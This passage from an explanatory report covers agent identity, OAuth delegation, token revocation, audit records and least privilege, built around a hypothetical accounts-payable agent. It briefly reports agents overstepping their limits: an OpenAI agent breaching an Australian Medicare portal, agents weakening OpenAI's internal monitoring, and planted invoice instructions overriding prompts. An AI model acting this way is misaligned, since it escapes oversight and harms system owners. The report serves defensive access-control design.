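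Rotating a credential replaces the key or certificate but keeps the identifier, so the agent's history stays continuous. A change of purpose needs more attention because it can happen without any new code. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email, files or payments. They recommend a fresh approval when an agent gains a tool or when a tool's definition changes.

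They also propose four states for an identity: registered, active, suspended and retired. If something looks wrong, the company can suspend the agent, which stops it without destroying the records needed for an investigation.

The agent probably has accounts in several services, and somebody has to keep them up to date. Many companies already use SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) to do this for employees. The protocol creates, updates and removes accounts as people join, move and leave. South describes an experimental extension that adds a record type for agents, AgenticIdentity, with its own attributes, owners and group memberships. When a company retires its accounts-payable agent, the company's central directory could send each connected service a request to delete the agent's account. Revoking only the current token would leave those accounts in place, and someone might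 later issue a new token for one of them.

South wants the identity permanently removed, whereas Surapani and colleagues want the audit records of retired identities kept. The company can satisfy both by deleting the agent's accounts and permissions everywhere, keeping its registration marked as retired, and never reusing the identifier. SCIM doesn't prove which program is calling, so the company would still need workload identity.

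None of this helps with an agent that nobody registered. An employee might connect one to a work mailbox using their own login, or run a script with a key copied from a colleague. Surapani and colleagues call these shadow agents, and point out that the systems these agents access may receive only a generic key. In the Gravitee survey, organisations reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern agents, but on average they actively monitored or secured only 47.1% of their deployed agents. The 47.1% figure may well be too high, because respondents couldn't count agents they didn't know about.

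Blocking every unregistered agent can make the problem worse. Otsuka and colleagues argue that employees with legitimate work will move their agents to channels the company doesn't log. Surapani and colleagues propose making registration easier than avoiding it. If registering an agent takes ten minutes and produces a working, limited credential, an employee has little reason to borrow a colleague's key. The inventory should also cover what each agent can call and what data can influence it, since a list of credentials wouldn't show that a harmless-looking assistant can send email.

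### When an agent changes or multiplies

When a vendor replaces an agent's model, the agent should keep its identifier, and its record should show the new version and the time of the change. If the agent then begins to misread credit notes, an investigator can compare drafts from before and after the change and see that the errors began with the upgrade. A new identifier would split the agent's history, and anyone who searched under one identifier would miss the rest.

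Some designs do give the upgraded agent a new identity. Otsuka and colleagues describe one that includes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the model's parameters and software version in the identity document, so that any modification invalidates the identity. This would expose a secretly substituted model, but it would also end the identity at every routine upgrade. A company that rents its model from a vendor usually can't compute the fingerprint itself. Surapani and colleagues treat a model or prompt change as a reason to revoke access, which fits more easily with a stable identifier. The company could suspend the agent's credential until someone has retested the agent, then issue a new credential under the old name.

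Prompt changes require more judgement. If the company raises the price difference its agent may accept from €3 to €5, it still has the same agent with a new version of its instructions. If it rewrites the prompt so that the agent negotiates discounts, the job and its risks are different, and the agent should get a new identifier. If the agent kept the old one, it would inherit permissions approved for matching invoices, and its history would mix two jobs. Issuing a new identifier for every edit would also be a mistake, because weekly edits would give one agent about fifty identities in a year. In any case, the log should record the exact prompt version so that an investigator can tell whether the €3 or the €5 limit applied to a disputed invoice.

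At the end of the quarter, the company runs a hundred copies of the agent at once. The copies should share the agent's identifier, and each should also have its own instance number. With only the shared identifier, an investigator looking at a duplicate payment couldn't tell whether one copy had drafted it twice or two copies had picked up the same invoice. The company also couldn't easily shut down a single faulty copy. If the copies had unrelated identifiers instead, an investigator would struggle to see what the agent had done as a whole, and limits would stop working, because a limit of €10,000 a day per agent would let the hundred copies spend €1 million a day between them.

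Kasselman and colleagues require an audit record to contain at least the agent's identifier, whom it acts for, the resource, the action, the decision, the time and a number for tracing the request. They don't specifically require an instance number or a model version, so a company that wants to investigate the cases above should log those too.

Finally, suppose the agent creates a sub-agent that spends 90 seconds reading a long supply contract. The sub-agent is a new actor and should have its own identifier, which expires with the task but remains in the log with a link to its parent. If the two shared an identifier and the contract's prices leaked, an investigator couldn't tell which of them had sent the prices. Without the link, the investigator could trace the leak only to a sub-agent that no longer existed and had no recorded owner.

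SPIRE may not be able to tell a sub-agent from its parent agent, because it identifies processes, and a sub-agent is often another series of model calls within the same harness. In that case, the harness has to record which agent made each tool call, and an investigator has to rely on the harness's log.

### Identification to outside services

SPIFFE works well when one organisation controls the machines. As South points out, an outside service can't inspect the company's infrastructure, so it has little basis for trusting an identity issued there. When the accounts-payable agent downloads an invoice from a supplier's website, the site typically receives an IP address (the network address the request came from) and a User-Agent string, a short text describing the client. Any program can copy the string, and unrelated customers of a cloud provider may share or reuse an address.

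Web Bot Auth is an IETF effort to give websites something more reliable. The IETF chartered the working group on 23 October 2025, according to IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, and set April 2026 as the deadline for its authentication standards. The main proposal, by Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, was still an individual draft in July. It works in four steps:

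1. The agent's operator publishes its public keys at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request with the matching private key. The signature covers at least the name of the site and an expiry time, and normally the address where the keys are.
3. The website fetches the keys, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature.
4. The website decides whether to allow, limit or block requests from agents that use that address.

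The web address is the identifier, so the operator can change keys without losing its reputation. A valid signature proves that the sender holds a key published at that address. Meunier and Major say the signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

The minimum signature is fairly weak. If it covers only the site's name, anyone who captures it can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. Agents can limit this risk by signing the particular page and action and adding a number that the site accepts only once. A stolen key also can't be revoked immediately, because after the operator removes it from the published list, each website may keep accepting it until it refreshes its copy of the list. These protections are probably good enough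 for downloading invoices, but a supplier should ask for more before it lets an agent change a bank account.

Web Bot Auth may also identify the wrong party for the supplier's purposes. South describes it as authenticating the agent platform, so if the company's agent runs on a vendor's browser service, the supplier might learn the vendor's name but nothing about the company.

Other proposals try to identify the agent itself. Under Google's A2A (Agent2Agent) protocol, an agent publishes an Agent Card that lists its name, skills and authentication requirements. Otsuka and colleagues note that these cards are self-declared, so a signature shows who published a card but not whether its contents are true. South also describes giving each agent instance a globally unique identifier and its own keys. One example is a decentralized identifier (DID), which an agent can use without a central identity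 provider. Surapani and colleagues consider this approach immature for tool use, partly because organisations haven't settled whose claims about an agent to trust or how quickly partners would learn that a claim had been withdrawn.

### Accountability and privacy

One argument for identifiers is that current ways of holding bots accountable are crude. A website that blocks an abusive bot by its IP address also blocks everyone else who uses that address, possibly for years. Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, adds that small bot operators suffer most, because they often can't control their addresses and lose their reputation when their address changes. He finds little opposition to auditing how bots behave, but the dispute is mostly about letting websites decide which bots get access.

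Critics of such control fear that websites will demand authentication from every bot. This would make it harder for new bots to get started and could make the web more centralised. Websites could also block agents and accessibility tools that people use to read pages in their own way. Supporters reply that websites already block bots, only less accurately, and that the growth of AI traffic justifies better controls. IETF's *WG Action*, the notice announcing the working group, commits the group to addressing effects on the web's openness. Meunier and Major also write that their protocol gives websites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently. But each website makes its own rules, so a large site could still turn unsigned agents away.

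Identifiers that let an auditor trace an agent also let others track the person behind it. If one employee's agent used the same identifier at a pharmacy, a union's website and a job board, the three could combine their records. To prevent this, Meunier and Major forbid keys tied to a specific individual. A key should represent a company, role or service, so that many people's requests look alike. This works for a large platform but offers little protection to a two-person firm with its own agent. They also advise against long-lived key identifiers, but their protocol keeps the web address constant through every key change so that websites can recognise a returning agent. Changing keys therefore does little to prevent tracking.

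Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a different tradeoff, in which an independent body vets the operator and issues an endorsement. The agent shows a website that it has a valid endorsement through a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. It then receives an anonymous credential with limited use. The website can restrict how many requests each agent makes, but it can't tell from the credential which agent is visiting or whether two visits came from the same one.

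The drawback is that websites can't use the scheme to audit individual bots or to keep lists of which bots they allow and refuse. Rescorla and Barnes also concede that some patterns of misuse become harder to detect, and their draft has not yet had significant security analysis.

Privacy and accountability also conflict inside a company. Otsuka and colleagues observe that hiding a credential's contents doesn't hide when and where an agent used it, and that a complete log of those events is in effect a detailed map of the company's agents. If each agent works for one employee, the log may also show a lot about that employee's day. Investigators need to connect events across agents and over time, which privacy protection is meant to prevent. Kasselman and colleagues recommend minimizing personal data in tokens and logging a token's identifier or hash instead of the whole token. That reduces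 what a leaked log would expose, but the employer can still connect the events.

How much identification a service can reasonably demand depends on what the agent does. A supplier whose public price list is only read by agents mainly needs to limit traffic, and an anonymous credential would be enough for that. If an agent can redirect a delivery or change a bank account, the supplier needs to know which customer to call when a change looks wrong.

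## Delegation: acting on someone's behalf

The accounts-payable agent's certificate identifies which program is calling the accounting system. The system must also determine whose authority the agent is using, because the finance manager, a subsidiary's bookkeeper and the company itself all have different permissions. An agent can use someone else's authority by delegation or by impersonation, which leave very different evidence.

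### Delegation and impersonation

Under delegation, the agent receives limited authority and remains identifiable as a separate actor, whereas under impersonation it uses another party's credentials and only that party is visible to the service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), internet standard RFC 8693, describes both for OAuth.

| | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
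| What the accounting system receives | A token for the finance manager | A token for the finance manager that also identifies the agent |
| What the log shows | The finance manager drafted a payment | The accounts-payable agent drafted a payment for the finance manager |
| Which rules the system can apply | The manager's | The manager's, plus stricter ones for the agent |
| How to block the agent at the service | Block the manager too | Block the agent alone |

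Jones and colleagues mention that an impersonation token can still be limited in scope and lifetime, or restricted to a single use. A ten-minute token that only allows the agent to prepare payments would limit the damage quite well, but the manager's name would still appear in the log.

Impersonation is particularly hard to avoid with agents that operate a browser because, as South explains, they act through the same pages as the person and never go through API controls.

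Some agents don't need a user's authority. If the accounts-payable agent processes the company's invoices every morning, regardless of who is on duty, the company can grant permissions directly to the agent's own account. This is often the simplest arrangement for scheduled work, since the agent keeps working when the finance manager changes jobs. Delegation is more useful when the result should depend on a particular person's rights, for example when the manager asks the agent to look up a contract that only part of the finance team may read.

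### The OAuth authorization flow

OAuth lets a person give an application access to an account without giving it the password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the July revision of MCP's rules, sets out the steps. For an agent that reaches the accounting system through an MCP server, the flow works like this:

1. The harness sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it and replies with the location of a document that identifies its authorization server, which issues the tokens. The reply should also list the scopes the request needs.
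2. The harness looks up the authorization server's details and presents a client ID, which identifies the application.
3. The harness invents a random secret and keeps it. It then opens the manager's browser at the authorization server, and passes along a hash of the secret, the scopes it wants and the address of the MCP server.
4. The manager signs in, sees what the application is asking for and agrees.
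5. The authorization server sends the browser back to the harness with a short code.
6. The harness exchanges the code for an access token and reveals the original secret. The authorization server hashes the secret and compares the result with the hash from step 3, so a thief who intercepted only the code can't use it.
7. The harness attaches the token to every request. The MCP server checks that the token is valid, that the authorization server issued it for this particular server, and that its scopes cover the operation.

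The agent never receives the manager's password, but the token from this flow may identify the agent only by its client ID, which South considers insufficient. The ID might belong to a desktop assistant that thousands of people use, in which case the log shows which product made the call but not which agent.

### Token exchange

Token exchange can produce a token that identifies both the manager and the agent. The harness sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the manager, and an actor token, which represents the agent. It also specifies the target service and the requested scopes. The server validates both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this manager. To decide, it can use a "may_act" claim in the manager's token, which identifies who is allowed to act for the manager.

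If the server agrees, it issues a signed token. A simplified one for the accounts-payable agent might contain:

```
{
  "iss":   "company-authorization-server",
  "aud":   "accounting-system",
  "sub":   "finance-manager",
  "act":   { "sub": "accounts-payable-agent" },
  "scope": "payments.prepare",
  "exp":   "09:10"
}
```

The fields "iss" and "aud" give the issuer and the audience, meaning the service that should accept the token. The subject, "sub", is the finance manager, and "act" identifies the agent as the current actor. The token expires at 09:10. (Real tokens use longer identifiers and express the time as a number of seconds.)

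The accounting system can now let the manager release payments but accept only drafts when the token's "act" field contains an agent. It could not apply this rule under impersonation.

Token exchange doesn't guarantee delegation. If the harness leaves out the actor token, the result can only be impersonation, and even if it sends both tokens, the authorization server may omit the actor from the token it issues. A company that wants both the user and the agent named in its logs should therefore inspect the tokens its server issues.

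A single request for access to several services can also result in more access than anyone intended. A request for the scopes "read" and "write" at both the mailbox and the accounting system covers every combination, including write access to the mailbox. Separate requests for "read" at the mailbox and "write" at the accounting system avoid this.

### OAuth assumptions that agents strain

In the authorization flow, a person approves access in a browser. Tabata (2026) observes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that traditional OAuth deployments often assume fairly short interactions, whereas an agent's task may run long after the user has left. The usual remedy is a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the harness exchanges for new access tokens. This lets the agent keep working overnight, but anyone who steals the refresh token may get the same continuing access.

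If the agent needs new authority at 3 a.m., it can use Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) to send a request to the manager's phone, then do other work until the manager answers. South considers CIBA well suited to occasional high-risk actions. Otsuka and colleagues object that it can't keep pace with autonomous agents. A manager who receives fifty requests may also read the later ones less carefully.

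OAuth also works best over a single hop from a client to a service. The MCP server in front of the accounting system may have to call a bank or a tax service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from forwarding the token it received. The server must obtain a separate token for the next service, and each service must reject tokens that are not meant for it. Otherwise any service that received the agent's token could use it elsewhere. However, the next service has information about the manager only if the new token includes it.

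The third difficulty is that clients request scopes before they know what the task will involve. Under MCP's "step-up" procedure, when a token lacks a necessary scope, the server replies with the scopes it needs and the client requests a new token. That request should include the scopes the client requested before, so that the agent doesn't lose permissions it still needs, but this means permissions tend to accumulate. An agent that starts the morning with permission to read invoices might also be able to prepare payments by ten and edit supplier records by eleven, and it would keep all three permissions until somebody issues a token with fewer scopes.

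South also considers agents shared by several people, a problem that OAuth's designers had less reason to consider. An agent in the finance team's chat channel takes requests from several people, but only some of them are allowed to see the payroll. If the agent answers one person's payroll question in the channel, everyone there can read the answer. South found no popular protocol that supports shared agents.

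### Remedies and their status

MCP's July revision is the most widely relevant remedy, although Tabata emphasises that it clarifies existing OAuth practice and adds no fundamentally new concepts. Among other changes, clients must check which authorization server sent a response, if the response identifies it. Authorization remains optional in MCP. Servers that run on the user's computer and communicate over standard input and output are supposed to take credentials from their environment instead, which in practice can mean an API key in a settings file.

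Companies can also move the consent decision away from individual employees. With Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* extension, an IT or security team decides which MCP servers employees' applications may use, which spares employees a series of consent screens. In *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, Carleton (2026) announced on 18 June that the extension was stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta were adopting it. Because the company's policy replaces the employee's consent, the policy should appear in the audit record.

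Several IETF drafts deal with access across applications or organisations. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), informally called Cross-App Access, describes how one application can get a token for another through the identity provider that the second already trusts for single sign-on. The OAuth working group has adopted the draft, which reached version 04 in May. A related draft on preserving identity and authorization information across trust domains is closer to completion. The IETF (2026) asked for final comments by 11 May on making it a proposed standard, and the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* lists version 14, dated 2 June.

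Proposals specific to agents are less settled. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025) would identify the agent when the user consents and make the agent authenticate itself when it collects the token. This would address the weakness of the client ID, but the draft expired in February 2026 without becoming a standard. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common way to show in a token that one party is using another's authority. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions, including evidence of the user's consent and delegation over several hops. Kasselman and colleagues prefer to apply existing standards where possible rather than define new protocols.

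*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a 2025 research proposal led by South, also builds on OAuth. It uses one token to identify the user, another to identify the agent, and a delegation token that refers to both and specifies what the user has authorized.

Keeping track of this work has become difficult. According to minutes from the IETF (2026), a participant in a June meeting of the OAuth working group had asked Claude to find drafts on agents and delegation. It found 32 from the previous six months, seven of them about the mechanics of delegation. The group's proposed new charter, in IETF's *WG Review*, includes agents that act for users across several administrative domains.

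A company can set up proper delegation between its own agents and its own systems today, if its authorization server supports token exchange. It has much less to rely on when an agent passes work to another organisation's agent.

### A chain from the manager to the payment service

Suppose the finance manager asks the accounts-payable agent to deal with an invoice from the pump maker. The agent gives the job to a sub-agent, which sends a draft to a payment service. The authority passed on should decrease with each handoff.

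| Party | Authority |
|---|---|
| Finance manager | Prepare and release payments of up to €100,000 |
| Accounts-payable agent | Prepare payments of up to €50,000 to approved suppliers, until noon |
| Sub-agent | Prepare payments of up to €48,000 to the pump maker, for ten minutes |
| Payment service | Accept or reject the draft; it receives no authority of its own |

With token exchange, the agent asks the authorization server for a narrower token for the sub-agent. The server can record the chain in nested "act" fields, with the sub-agent in the outer field as the current actor and the accounts-payable agent in the inner field as the prior actor. Using a central server makes policy easier to control, but South notes that each exchange adds delay.

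Jones and colleagues require the payment service to base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. The prior actors in the nested history are there only for information. If the company suspends the accounts-payable agent, the payment service must not reject the sub-agent's token just because the suspended agent appears in its history. Instead, the authorization server has to refuse to issue new tokens, and a separate mechanism has to cancel those already in use.

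Attenuating tokens take a different approach, in which the holder can add restrictions without contacting the issuer. Macaroons, a format that Google researchers introduced in 2014, do this with a keyed hash called an HMAC. It is easy to compute in one direction and practically impossible to reverse. The payment service has a secret key K, and the chain looks like this:

s₀ = HMAC(K, token number)

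s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "at most €50,000, until noon")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "pump maker only, at most €48,000")

The accounts-payable agent receives s₁ and its restriction. To delegate, it adds another restriction and computes s₂. It then gives the sub-agent s₂, the token number and the list of restrictions, but not s₁. The payment service repeats the calculation from K, checks that the result is s₂, and then checks the payment against every restriction.

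If the sub-agent deletes the second restriction, it needs s₁ to make the token valid again, and it can't compute s₁ from s₂. It could add a new restriction of "at most €90,000", but the €48,000 limit would still apply. Each holder can therefore only narrow the authority or leave it unchanged.

This holds only if the payment service can interpret and enforce each restriction, and if the sub-agent can't obtain s₁. The second condition is hard to guarantee when parent and sub-agent run in the same harness. Macaroons also don't automatically record who added a restriction, so they can preserve the limits on a payment without the names of the agents involved.

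Narrowing a token's scopes also does not guarantee the right limits. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that choose scopes by how closely their meaning matches the task. If such a system picks the wrong supplier, the cryptography will still protect the wrong restriction.

A limit on each sub-agent also doesn't cap the total. Two sub-agents with limits of €48,000 each could prepare €96,000 of payments. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record in which each sub-agent reserves part of the budget before it acts. The check and the reservation must happen as one indivisible step, or both sub-agents could find the same €50,000 available and each claim it.

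Now suppose the sub-agent puts its drafts in a queue, and the program that processes the queue uses one shared API key for the payment service. The records up to the queue prove that the manager authorized the agent and that the agent authorized the sub-agent. The payment service's log shows only that somebody used the key at 09:04. If several sub-agents were working then, an investigator can compare times and amounts to make a reasonable guess about which one drafted the payment, but that guess may be hard to defend in a dispute. The €48,000 limit probably no longer applies either, since the key works for any payment.

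A single weak link can therefore break the trail even when every other signature is valid. Otsuka and colleagues identify the lack of a deployed standard for verifying multi-hop delegation chains as a central gap in accountability. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, within the limits that person set, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions end to end.

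### Withdrawing consent

At ten o'clock the finance manager withdraws the agent's authority. What this stops depends on how far each piece of work has progressed.

| Work at ten o'clock | Effect of revoking the agent's token | What else the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| A payment is waiting in the company's queue | Perhaps none, if the queue has its own credential | Check the manager's consent again before sending |
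| A sub-agent is still working | Perhaps none until its own token expires | Revoke that token or stop the sub-agent |
| The payment service has received a request | None | Ask the service to cancel it |
| A request has timed out | Blocks a retry | Ask the service whether the payment went through |
| The agent has copied a contract | Blocks further reading | Restrict what the agent can do with the copy |
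| A supplier has received an email | None | Deal with the consequences |

The sub-agent can keep working because token exchange is a one-time event. Jones and colleagues explain that the old and new tokens are not tightly linked, so revoking one does not necessarily revoke the other. A company that wants revoking one token to revoke the other has to build or buy that feature. South points to the Shared Signals Framework, a protocol that lets an identity provider quickly notify other services that somebody has lost access. But attenuating tokens that agents create offline are harder to revoke, because the issuer may not know they exist.

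Short token lifetimes limit the problem, but less for an agent than for a person. An agent that drafts two payments a second could draft 1,200 before a ten-minute token expires. South therefore suggests also limiting the number of operations. A sub-agent that handles only one invoice could have a credential that works once.

A sub-agent can have more than one legitimate source of authority. If accounts payable and the treasury department both use the same contract-reading sub-agent, withdrawing one department's consent shouldn't stop the other's work. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that records these relationships as a graph and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one independent path of authority remains. The company still has to keep the two departments' work separate, or the sub-agent could use the treasury's authority to finish the accounts-payable job.

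Timeouts create a risk of duplicate payments. An ordinary program can retry with the same request number, so the payment service can detect the repeat. An agent might instead respond to a timeout by splitting the €48,000 into two payments of €24,000, each with a new number, and the service would not detect either as a duplicate. Until the company knows what happened to the original request, it should treat that €48,000 of the budget as possibly spent.

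The theft of integration tokens from Salesloft's Drift in August 2025 shows how much harm standing access can cause. Drift is a chat tool for sales teams, and its customers had authorised it to connect to their Salesforce accounts. Google's threat intelligence group reported that an attacker used the stolen tokens to export data from many of these accounts between 8 August and at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the active tokens on 20 August. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

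The customers may have consented months or years earlier, but the tokens still worked when nobody at those companies was using Drift. According to MCP's security guidance, requests with a stolen token can look legitimate to the service that receives them. Revoking the tokens stopped further access but couldn't bring back the exported data. Some of the records contained passwords and keys for other systems, which their owners then had to replace. Agents that hold refresh tokens for a company's email, sales and accounting systems create the same kind of exposure, although an AI agent didn't cause this theft. Deleting connections that nobody uses is one of the easier ways to reduce it.

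### What an audit record must contain

The minimum log entry that Kasselman and colleagues require is not enough for a delegation chain, because the entry for the final payment doesn't show how the sub-agent got its authority. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue that existing audit systems often log isolated events, and that a useful record has to link intent, delegation, authorization and execution.

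For the €48,000 draft, this would mean keeping:

- the manager's request and the version of the permission that covered it
- each transfer of authority, with the parties, the limits and the expiry time
- each service's decision to allow or reject the request, and the policy it applied
- the exact draft, including the bank account number
- any approval, linked to the version of the draft that the person saw
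- the outcome, even if it is "unknown"
- any withdrawal of consent, and when each service learned of it

The last item is easy to overlook. If the manager withdrew consent at 10:00 and the payment left at 10:04, the company needs to know whether the payment service failed to act on the withdrawal or had not yet received it.

The agent's own account of why it acted may help, but it can't replace the services' records, because a model can give a plausible explanation that doesn't match what happened.

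### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that somebody used a particular key on particular data, but not that a person read the data or understood the consequences.

The executed transaction may differ from the one that was approved. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes two people who approve a payment file on screen before their company sends the bank a different one, and a transfer whose destination account changed after somebody approved the invoice. The paper proposes computing a hash of the complete transaction, including the payee, destination account and amount, and tying the approval to that hash. If anyone changes the account number afterwards, the hash no longer matches and the payment should fail. All the authors are executives at ChainIT, which sells systems of this kind, but the technique is sound and doesn't depend on ChainIT's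 product.

Binding an approval to a transaction makes it possible to detect later changes, but it doesn't show that the approver understood the transaction. Suppose the fraudulent account number was already in the draft when the manager approved it. The hash will match, and the record will contain strong cryptographic evidence that the manager approved the fraudulent payment. If the screen displayed only the supplier's name, the manager had no chance to notice the wrong account number. An investigator would therefore want to know what the screen displayed as well as what the signature covered.

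Some signatures don't reflect a user's decision about the particular transaction. South describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a user signs an "Intent Mandate" for a general instruction and a "Cart Mandate" for a specific purchase. If the user has authorized the task in advance and the purchase meets the conditions precisely, the agent can generate the Cart Mandate on the user's behalf. This is reasonable for ordering printer paper, but the record should show that the person approved the conditions and the agent approved the cart.

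### Responsibility and late notification

The agents discussed so far had some authority to begin with, but in June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

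In such a case, a delegation record can't show that the portal's owner is responsible, because the owner never gave the agent permission to do what it did. The natural place to look for responsibility is the organisation that ran the agent, since it chose the agent's task and tools and has the records that connect the agent's actions to a team or a person. The portal's owner may see only unfamiliar traffic in its own log.

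With only that half of the evidence for three months, the owner can't properly assess the damage, warn the people affected or make sure that it keeps the relevant logs, which many organisations delete on a schedule. For the accounts-payable agent, the company should name a person to notify a supplier or bank if the agent exceeds its authority, and set a deadline in hours or days. Contracts can extend the same duty to the vendor that runs the agent. They offer little help to a stranger whose system an agent enters uninvited, so in that case the duty has to come from law or the operator's own policy.

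## Least privilege: giving an agent only the access it needs

A delegation record can show that the accounts-payable agent acts for the finance manager, but the company still has to decide how much of the manager's authority the agent should have. The usual answer is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Every program and user should have the fewest privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks. If the agent can't edit bank details, neither a misread invoice nor an instruction a stranger planted in one can lead it to change those details and divert a payment.

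### Calculating excess authority

Excess authority can be calculated by subtraction:

excess authority = permissions granted − permissions the task needs

Suppose the company gives the agent the role that its accounts-payable clerks already have. The alternative is a grant written for matching invoices.

| Permission | Needed for the task | In the clerk's role | In the task-specific grant |
|---|---|---|---|
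| Read the invoice mailbox | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read purchase orders and delivery records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read supplier records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Draft payments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Email suppliers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Export supplier records | No | Yes | Yes |
| Edit suppliers' addresses | No | Yes | No |
| Edit suppliers' bank details | No | Yes | No |
| Add suppliers | No | Yes | No |
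| Delete invoices | No | Yes | No |
| Release small payments | No | Yes | No |
| Read staff expense claims | No | Yes | No |

The clerk's role has twelve permissions and the task needs five, so seven are excess. The task-specific grant still has one excess permission, because this accounting system doesn't offer read access to supplier records without export access.

The count weights all permissions equally, although losing control of bank details is far worse than losing control of addresses. It also leaves out how many records each permission covers. Processing an invoice from the pump maker requires access to only one supplier's record, so if the company has 400 suppliers, access to the other 399 is also excess. Subtracting the permissions the agent has from those the task needs gives the missing permissions, without which the task fails.

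### How much access goes unused

Agents often start with permissions designed for people, which tend to be broad. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), a joint study with the data security company Cyera, covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion application permissions. Over 90 days, 96% of the permissions went unused. Workers opened 9% of the sensitive data they could reach, and 31% of workers could modify or delete sensitive data.

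Much of the 96% of permissions that went unused belonged to people who never opened the application. In most applications, only 4% of workers took any action, according to Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026). Those workers left 83% of their permissions unused, which is the more relevant figure for an agent that takes over someone's work. The averages probably cover different groups of applications, because if 4% of workers used 17% of their permissions and nobody else used any, overall use would be 0.7% instead of 4%.

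Counting unused permissions is an imperfect way to measure excess access. Oso counts each kind of action on a kind of resource as one permission, and a single use in 90 days counts as using it. A sales manager who may read 500 records but reads only one has therefore used that permission, so the measure misses excess access to individual records. It also treats permission to close the annual accounts as unused for most of the year, even though somebody needs it.

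Oso sells software that restricts agents' permissions, and both companies benefit if readers find the results alarming. Their sample consists of organisations that already invest in such tools. In Oso's *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026), chief executive Graham Neray says the gap at the average enterprise is "almost certainly worse". This is plausible, but the study didn't measure it. The press release also predicts that agents will use every permission they have, but the study observed people. An agent makes only the calls its model generates, so it may leave some permissions unused, but the danger is that nothing stops it from using them.

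*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 methods (operations that a service offers to programs) when its advertised actions needed only 32. The extra access allowed it to modify and delete emails, although the interface described the connector as read-only. Six of the nine connectors compared had more access than they needed, but Claude's Gmail and calendar connectors did not. The vendors may have changed these settings since late 2025.

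Microsoft's July 2026 guidance describes how agents end up with more access than they need. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so somebody adds write access without redesigning the role. Microsoft also warns about teams that grant administrator rights to get a pilot moving and never reduce them.

### An instruction is not a permission

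Removing the agent's permission to change bank details is safer than leaving it with the clerk's role and writing "never change bank details" in its prompt. An instruction only influences what the model tries to do, so the bank details can still change if the model misreads the instruction or a doctored invoice overrides it. The accounting system, or a control in front of it, checks permissions when the agent attempts a change, and blocks the call if the agent lacks the permission.

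An instruction to do something doesn't create a permission. "Clear today's invoices" doesn't specify whether the agent may add a supplier or release a payment. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken its internal monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites a measurement of agents that went beyond their tasks without malicious prompting, at rates of up to 17.1%. None of the access-control papers in Rashidi's review addressed this problem.

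Surapani and colleagues treat a model's tool call as a proposal that the system must still authorize. They suggest translating each request into an "authorization envelope", a structured record of the permitted operations, objects, recipients and time window, and of how far the agent may delegate. For "clear today's invoices", the envelope might allow drafts to approved suppliers until noon but forbid changes to supplier records.

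Information that an agent finds while working can help it choose among the actions it is allowed to take, but shouldn't add to them. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a trusted directory that identifies an approved recipient and a document that contains an instruction to copy in someone else. The directory helps the agent make a decision the user has already allowed, whereas following the document's instruction would be a new disclosure. Similarly, a letter announcing a supplier's new bank account is evidence that somebody wants the change, but someone at the company with authority over supplier records has to approve it.

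### Roles, attributes and capabilities

Access systems express permissions in three main ways, and many combine them.

| Model | Basis for the decision | A rule for the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based | The role that the company has assigned to the agent | An agent with the role "invoice matcher" may draft payments. |
| Attribute-based | Facts about the agent, the resource, the action and the circumstances | An agent may draft a payment if the supplier is approved, its bank details are at least 30 days old and the amount does not exceed the order total. |
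| Capability-based | Possession of an unforgeable ticket | Whoever presents this ticket may draft one payment of up to €48,000 to the pump maker, for order 4471, before 09:10. |

Roles are easy to review because an auditor can read the list and see who has each one. Roles based on departments fit agents badly, since a department does many jobs and the agent does one. Microsoft recommends building roles around the smallest meaningful tasks, such as creating a draft ticket. Even then, the role in the table allows a draft of any size to any supplier.

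Attribute-based rules can take the details of each payment into account, but they depend on accurate data. An agent shouldn't be able to edit the attributes that limit it. If it can mark a supplier as approved, for example, it can get around a rule that allows payments only to approved suppliers.

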